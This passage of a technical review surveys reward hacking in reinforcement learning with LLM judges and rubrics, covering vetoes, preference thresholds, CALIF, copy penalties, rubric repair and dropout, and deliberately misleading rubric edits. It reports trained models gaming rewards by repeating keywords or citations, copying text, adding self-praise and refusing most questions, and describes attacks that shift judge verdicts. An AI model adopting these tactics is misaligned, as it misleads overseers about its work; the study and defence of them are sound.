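Here z is the normalized preference reward, and v is 1 if the detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image without faults gets no extra credit. In a second version, avoiding the faults earned a reward with the same weight as each of the other rewards. The table shows how often two held-out judges preferred the trained model's images to the starting model's, with a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes.

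| Use of the fault detectors | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The veto did much better than the added reward, and the ranking was the same when PickScore replaced the preference model. But the veto only matched the run without detectors, so the experiment shows that a veto can avoid the harm of a badly designed added reward, not that it raises overall quality. Giving the added reward a smaller weight might also have reduced the harm.

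The veto changed which images won. Clean text accounted for 9 percent of the trained model's wins, up from 3 percent without detectors, but the trained model's clear losses to the starting model also rose, from 204 to 234 out of 1,000 prompts. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the win rate to 66.0 percent with Gemini as the judge. Each result comes from a single random seed.

### Format rules combined with a preference reward

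The numbers are clearer for instruction following, because programs can check the main criterion and the omitted quality falls a long way. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a Tülu 3 8B model on formal constraints. The reward ignored whether the answer addressed the request, as it did in the IFTrain runs by Goldstein and colleagues. One trained model was asked to work out a flower shop's best price while including certain keywords, and it repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

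Their remedy adds a general preference model, which scores how good the whole response is. If V is the reward for the constraints and S the preference score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

This is a threshold with a fixed bonus, so a preference score of 12 earns no more than a score of 8. It is gentler than a veto because, with one constraint worth 1 point, an answer that meets the constraint but has a low preference score still earns 0.5, more than an answer that violates it. The threshold is 7 because that was about the preference model's average score.

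The table adds two benchmarks to IFBench. IFEval also tests formal constraints, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare general answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference threshold | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The threshold recovered most of the loss in general quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The comparison is imperfect because the combined run sampled 8 answers per prompt and the standard setup sampled 16. Still, the size of the trade-off suggests that the two goals often conflict in this task, since many answers that satisfy a hard constraint are poor. *IFDecorator* (2025) argues that mixed rewards trade one ability for another without removing the cause of the hacking.

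### A floor set by the starting model

A floor can also come from the model's own behaviour before training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CALIF for the same problem of omission. CALIF uses the probability that the frozen starting model assigns to an answer, rather than a second judge, to estimate how well the answer fits the request.

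Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then shows the starting model only the request, and computes the average log-probability per token of each answer. The constrained answer gives a lower bound ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer gives an upper bound ℓ₁. During training, CALIF computes the same quantity ℓ for every new answer and sets the reward as follows, where V is again the reward for the constraints:

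- V if ℓ < ℓ₀
- V + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and V > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

An answer outside the bounds gets no bonus. One below the lower bound probably fits the request less well than the starting model's constrained answer did, and one above the upper bound is suspiciously predictable, for instance because it repeats itself.

Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF on five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. With CALIF, the IFBench score rose to 34.6 and the quality rating was 4.59. Given a prompt to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, the model trained only on constraints answered "config", while the CALIF model wrote a short explanation.

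They also removed parts of the method for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | IFBench | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that rises with probability | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

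The last row shows the effect of rewarding the second signal without limit. The policy wrote long, repetitive answers to which the starting model assigned very high probability, and quality fell further than it did with no protection. The lower bound was mainly responsible for preserving quality, and the upper bound kept the policy from exploiting the measure.

A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result. At the setting where quality matched the starting model's 3.98, the IFBench score rose only to 23.0. CALIF withholds its bonus only from answers that fit the request badly, whereas the KL penalty discourages every kind of change.

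Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood bounds with an LLM judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Answers received the 0.1 bonus if they met at least one constraint and scored above that judge's average. This is close to a paired constraint judge, except that an answer below the threshold keeps its constraint reward.

| Model | Method | IFBench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
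| Tülu 3 8B | LLM judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | LLM judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |

Training with the LLM judge produced answers with higher quality ratings but slightly worse compliance. Part of the advantage in quality ratings may come from using the same prompt for the training judge and the final evaluator. On three broader benchmarks of instruction following, CALIF did better on most measures.

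### When a penalty moves the damage elsewhere

Protecting one quality can lead the policy to sacrifice another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker judged to be supported by the passages. It didn't depend on whether the model wrote those sentences itself or copied them, so copying was a case of omission.

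A model can easily raise this reward by copying. In one set of human labels, 12.2 percent of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of those they copied. At those rates, a model that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981, even if its own writing became no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO, with a KL penalty, and with a penalty for copying. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how closely the answers match the reference answers.

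| Training | Text copied | Empty sentences | Refusals | Words | Reward | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 73.5 | 87.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 13.7 | 98.9 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 60.0 | 92.3 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 36.9 | 92.0 | 20.2 |

The copy penalty cut the share of copied text from 38.8 to 11.8 percent. But the model then refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions, and its output matched the reference answers less closely than plain GRPO's did. Refusals and empty sentences contain little that a checker could reject, so they became the next easiest way to get a high reward. A developer who tracked only the reward and the copying rate would have considered the run a success.

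The penalty in this experiment was a formula that measured copied text, not an LLM judge, and it lowered the reward without setting a minimum standard. But a gate that checked only for copying could fail in the same way, because a refusal would pass it.

Their own solution gives a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from the good sentences around it. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the median error rate of original sentences fell by 38 percent, and the number of supported original sentences rose by 46 percent. Two LLM judges rated the complete answers about level with the starting model's, so the method improved reliability but not overall quality.

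### Exploitation, calibration and cost

A policy can exploit the second judge just as it exploits the main one. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gave a legal model an extra reward for the share of its citations that refer to real statutes. Over training, this reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to cite the same real statutes repeatedly, and the average number of citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5.

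An answer with three real citations and one invented one scores 0.75. Repeating a real citation nine more times raises the score to 12/13, or 0.92, even though the invented one is still there. A floor would stop the reward from growing once the score reached it, but repetition would remain the easiest way to get there. Counting each statute once would close this loophole. The paper's method instead switches the extra reward off when it stops helping, and this led to better results on the legal task.

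Once a readability judge is part of the reward, it is no longer held out, so the developer needs another measure of readability. *IFDecorator* keeps its diagnostic measures out of the reward for this reason.

The floor also needs calibrating, because a score of 0.5 from one judge isn't always equivalent to 0.5 from another. One of Yue and Vance's correctness judges accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers at its default threshold of 0.5, and many of those answers were wrong. They raised the threshold until the judge accepted 50 or 35 percent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge in each training environment, since judges use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale.

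Noise also matters near the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the readability judge's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Answer C, which sits exactly on the floor, then fails half the time, and its average reward drops from 0.85 to about 0.43. B almost always passes, so its average stays close to 0.80. Training with a noisy judge therefore pushes the policy some way above the floor, which protects readers a little but also brings back a small reward for polish.

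The right floor may depend on the prompt. For example, photorealism is desirable when the prompt calls for a photograph but not when it calls for a cartoon. When Ban and colleagues applied their detectors to every prompt, the win rate under Gemini fell from 63.5 to 55.9 percent with their own preference model, though it hardly changed with PickScore.

When two qualities conflict, setting a floor for one can lower the other. Huang and colleagues found that training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points, while training only on instruction following lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. Mixing the tasks often reduced overall performance, so they trained on instruction following first and added the creative tasks later.

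A second judge can double the number of judge calls. For 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, one pass through the data takes 160,000 calls instead of 80,000. A gate that runs first, as in *MEMENTO*, can avoid some of these calls because an answer that fails needs no correctness score. If 30 percent of answers fail, the average drops from 2 calls per answer to 1.7. CALIF uses even less compute because it reuses the starting model that the KL penalty already requires and adds at most one extra pass through that model per answer.

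## Rewriting the rubric and checking for losses

A second judge needs its own prompt, threshold and budget. Developers can instead keep one judge and change its rubric, either by rewording the exclusion clause or by changing which criteria count during training. Most of these methods help with qualities that a rubric omits or covers badly, but only some could restore a quality that the rubric tells the judge to disregard.

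### Narrowing the clause

Designers who write "ignore style" usually want the judge to stop rewarding extra polish but still penalize unreadable text. A narrower clause could read, "Do not reward extra formatting, but mark down text that a reader cannot follow." If the judge obeys it, this clause enforces a minimum standard of readability, as a second judge would, but with a single call.

The deduction for unreadable text should be small. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the deduction is 0.3. An unreadable correct answer scores 0.7, still far more than a readable wrong one. If the deduction were larger than 1, the readable wrong answer would score higher. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's rescaling makes a small deduction as effective as a large one.

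A paired test can show whether the wording works. Under the narrow clause, adding needless headings to a plain, correct answer should leave the score unchanged, and garbling the answer's sentences should lower it. The test should also include slang and non-native phrasing, because the essay judges tested by Jadhav and colleagues penalized both despite instructions not to. Allowing a judge to mark down unclear text could increase those penalties.

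In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested edits of this kind, though not this exact wording. Their system audits reusable rubrics and repairs weak criteria. A language model repairs a criterion by choosing from a fixed set of edits, which includes adding "do-not-reward clauses", capping the score, and replacing abstract terms with things a judge can observe. An edited criterion can have at most 150 words and at most two clauses against gaming.

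To test how easily a criterion can be exploited, an attacking model is given the criterion and writes responses meant to score well while violating its intent. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, without access to the scores, checks whether responses that got 7 or more violate the intent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, agreement between judges (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), and accuracy in predicting human preferences.

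| Rubric | Successful attacks | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, with a limit on lost agreement | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, with no such limit | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The edits made the rubrics harder to exploit and hardly changed their accuracy. But the figures combine every type of edit, so the effect of a do-not-reward clause alone is unknown. A majority of human annotators also agreed with only 72.7 percent of the violations flagged by the model that confirmed the attacks. Roy and colleagues left training with these rubrics to future work.

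Their audit of six rubric sources gives a reason not to rely on agreement between judges. Judges agreed least (0.319) when using rubrics from a method called Auto-Rubric, yet those rubrics were the hardest to exploit, with 29.7 percent of attacks succeeding. Judges agreed much more (0.558) when using rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI, but 51.7 percent of attacks on those rubrics succeeded.

Another of Roy and colleagues' repairs keeps only the criteria on which the response people preferred usually scores higher. It raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. They note that a criterion about length or brevity may favour the preferred response only about half the time, so this repair could remove it. That criterion might still be needed in training to stop a policy from writing ever longer answers.

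### Criteria against known tricks

*AdvancedIF* stopped self-praise by adding two short questions to every rubric. The judge checks whether the response is clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and whether it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. The policy earns a reward only if the judge finds every criterion met, so a response that fails either check gets no reward.

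In one example, a user wants five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the two criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them followed most of its jokes with a note about the requirements met, revised one joke, and printed the whole set repeatedly. The evidence for the criteria consists of such samples, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred.

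The all-or-nothing reward may matter as much as the wording. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the reward is the fraction met, failing one of these questions lowers the reward by only a tenth of the maximum. In *AdvancedIF*, the all-or-nothing reward also improved overall instruction following, with a score of 58.1 compared with 53.6 for the fractional reward.

A developer could use this method to restore an explicitly excluded quality by adding a criterion for it, but somebody has to notice the loss first. The exclusion clause must also apply only to the other criteria, or the judge will have contradictory instructions.

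### Finding new criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automated the search for missing criteria. Before each update, the current policy and a comparison model (either the starting model or the policy from the previous step) each answer a prompt eight times. OpenAI's o3-mini then reads the answers in pairs, looks for differences and signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, which join the human-written ones for that update.

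They justify this with a bound on the error in the training update:

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · Σ|w_missing|

Here g_true is the update that a complete rubric would give, and g_rubric is the update that the actual rubric gives. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. An exclusion clause leaves the excluded quality's weight in that sum.

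The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests. The length-controlled column adjusts for the AlpacaEval judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new criteria, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
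| With new criteria, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written criteria alone raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-controlled win rate, so much of that gain probably came from longer answers. The new criteria improved both win rates. Some of them addressed qualities that rubrics often omit. For example, one required the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

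The method is less suited to explicit exclusions. o3-mini is prompted to find differences "not already covered by the existing rubrics", and it may treat style as covered if the rubric includes "ignore style". Developers could hide the clause from o3-mini or ask about the excluded quality by name. They should also compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, which will show the whole loss if readability falls slightly at every step. A comparison with the previous step's answers would show almost no difference.

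People should read a sample of the new criteria too. In one printed example, the prompt is about making a chemical from glyoxal, but one set of new criteria is about protecting human neurons. The mismatch may be only a mistake in the figure.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before any policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model wrote for one request and repeats these steps:

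1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that never sees the rubric checks whether the flaw is real and substantially harms the task.
3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the flaw.
4. The judge scores the same answer again. If it now loses marks, a reviewer checks that the change is justified and that the other valid criteria have survived.

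The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Across nine sets of paired answers, the judge picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1 percent with the unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent with the method in *Chasing the Tail*. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing flawed answers.

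They then trained three policies on 2,000 general chat requests and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. One of its scores measures communication quality, which is close to what an "ignore style" clause excludes.

| Policy | Starting model | Unrepaired rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
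| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 |

Communication improved by about three points on each of the three policies with RubricArmor, but fell slightly on all of them with the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. The judge in this test was GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family as GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, so the two may share some preferences.

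RubricArmor could restore an omitted quality if its loss is serious enough. A slightly clumsy answer would not count as a successful attack, because the quality judge confirms only substantial harm. The scoring prompt also has an exclusion clause, which tells the judge not to "score the answer by its overall style", and it stays in place because the repairs change only the criteria. An attack with an unreadable answer could still lead to a new readability criterion, which the judge would score separately.

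### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric's wording but remove a random share of the criteria for each prompt at each training step, always leaving at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They use the same subset for all answers to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare the answers. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning reward at every step. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method adds no calls.

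They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B model.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
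| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the score's decline after its peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60 percent of the criteria removed the benefit, and the late average was 27.7, lower than without dropout.

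The medical gains could be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from one run, but Yang and colleagues repeated the 50 percent setting for the 4B model in medicine, and the two runs had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 8B model's gain in medicine. The 8B model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

When several criteria express the same requirement, dropping one leaves the others in place. If three equivalent criteria each have a 50 percent chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar text and drops each group as a whole. It raised the 8B model's late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

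Dropout can't restore an excluded quality, because it only samples from criteria that already exist. It may help when a rubric scores a quality but the policy has learned a shortcut that satisfies the criterion. Even then, it may mainly improve other qualities. At step 600, dropping half the criteria raised the 8B model's pass rate on HealthBench's context-awareness criteria from 31.3 to 44.0 percent, but raised its pass rate on communication criteria only from 35.4 to 35.9 percent.

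### Edits that pass a benchmark and still shift verdicts

Any change to a rubric, even a sensible narrowing of an exclusion clause, can affect verdicts in unexpected places. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be when someone causes it on purpose.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a rubric to correct a list of supposed mistakes by the judge, Qwen3-14B. The mistakes listed for benchmark questions were real, but the list also included correct verdicts on a second set of questions, the target, and labeled them as wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was not told this, so its rewrites were attempts to improve the rubric. The researchers kept only the rewrites that did at least as well as the original on a validation sample from the benchmark, and of those they chose the one that did worst on the target.

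On new benchmark questions, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +2.0 points, so the chosen rubrics looked harmless. The table shows accuracy on the target. Its middle column covers rubrics edited only to do well on the benchmark, with no attempt to mislead.

| Target questions | Original rubric | Edited for benchmark only | Edited to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, general chat | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
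| Helpfulness, creative requests | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The middle column is the better guide for an honest developer. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three of the four cases and rose in the other. Reading the rubric might not reveal a problem, because in blind comparisons both people and language models tended to prefer the misleading versions to the originals.

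The shift also appeared in trained models. Ding and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from each rubric, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On the target questions, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the model trained with the misleading rubric to the one trained with the original in only about 40 percent of comparisons. In one case, the new rubric favoured shorter responses, and the resulting model gave one-token answers where a brief explanation would have been better. A clause meant to discourage padding could also make answers too short.

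Checking the rubric on a second benchmark cut the loss on general chat from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but the loss on RMB stayed at 27.9 points. Developers should therefore test a reworded clause on human-labelled pairs from the prompts they will train on.

### A procedure for finding losses

To check for losses, the developer first lists the qualities users want from the output. For each one, they note whether the rubric scores it, instructs the judge to disregard it, or doesn't mention it, and whether the judge has the information to assess it. Every quality the rubric doesn't score needs a separate measure, and some can be measured directly with a statistic.

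| Output | Direct statistics | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, headings, share of answers that hit the length limit | Whether a reader can follow the text |
| Code | Changed lines, warnings from static analysis | Whether names and structure are clear |
| Images | Saturation, brightness, whiteness | Deformed objects |

A held-out judge can catch much of what the statistics miss. It should come from a different model family than the training judge, and its prompt should omit the exclusion clause and ask only about the excluded quality. The developer should first test it on pairs in which one version has been deliberately damaged, because some common image-quality scores did little better than chance on such pairs.

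The first measurement comes before training, on held-out prompts. Later measurements use the same prompts and sampling settings, perhaps every 20 steps as in *Rubric Dropout*. The trend is more informative than the level, because a constant bias in the judge shifts every score equally and can't produce a decline. Scoring correct and incorrect answers separately also helps, since a change in their mix can alter the average.

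Small samples can hide a loss. If 70 percent of answers are readable and each check uses 200 independent answers, two checks can differ by about 9 points by chance. With 1,000 answers per check, that falls to about 4 points.

The cost of these checks is manageable. Suppose training takes 600 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, and the judge is called once per answer. That makes 614,400 calls. Checking 200 answers before training and every 20 steps during it takes 6,200 calls, about 1 percent as many. If each of those calls costs 20 times as much as a training call, as Claude calls did in the dropout experiments, the checks add about 20 percent to the cost of judging.

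Comparing verdicts with and without the rubric can expose losses that nobody listed, as it did for the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues. A third condition, which removes only the exclusion clause, helps identify the cause. The same judge compares answers from the starting model and the trained one under all three conditions, with each pair shown in both orders. If the judge prefers the trained model under the full rubric but switches to the starting model when the clause is removed, the excluded quality has probably declined. If its preference reverses only when the whole rubric is removed, the cause is more likely an omitted quality or a badly chosen weight.

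People should also read some of the trained model's outputs, unlabeled and mixed with outputs from the starting model. If a fault affects 5 percent of outputs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Readers should check the highest-scoring outputs separately, because tricks that raise the score tend to be more common there. For readability, timing readers on a task such as finding an error gives stronger evidence than asking for their general impression.

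If a measure falls, the simplest response is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the science experiment, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, while late checkpoints with dropout averaged 57.4 at most, so checking regularly and going back to the best checkpoint would have preserved more quality than dropout did. If a developer uses a judge to choose the checkpoint, that judge's score on the same prompts will be slightly too high, so the final measurement needs new prompts.
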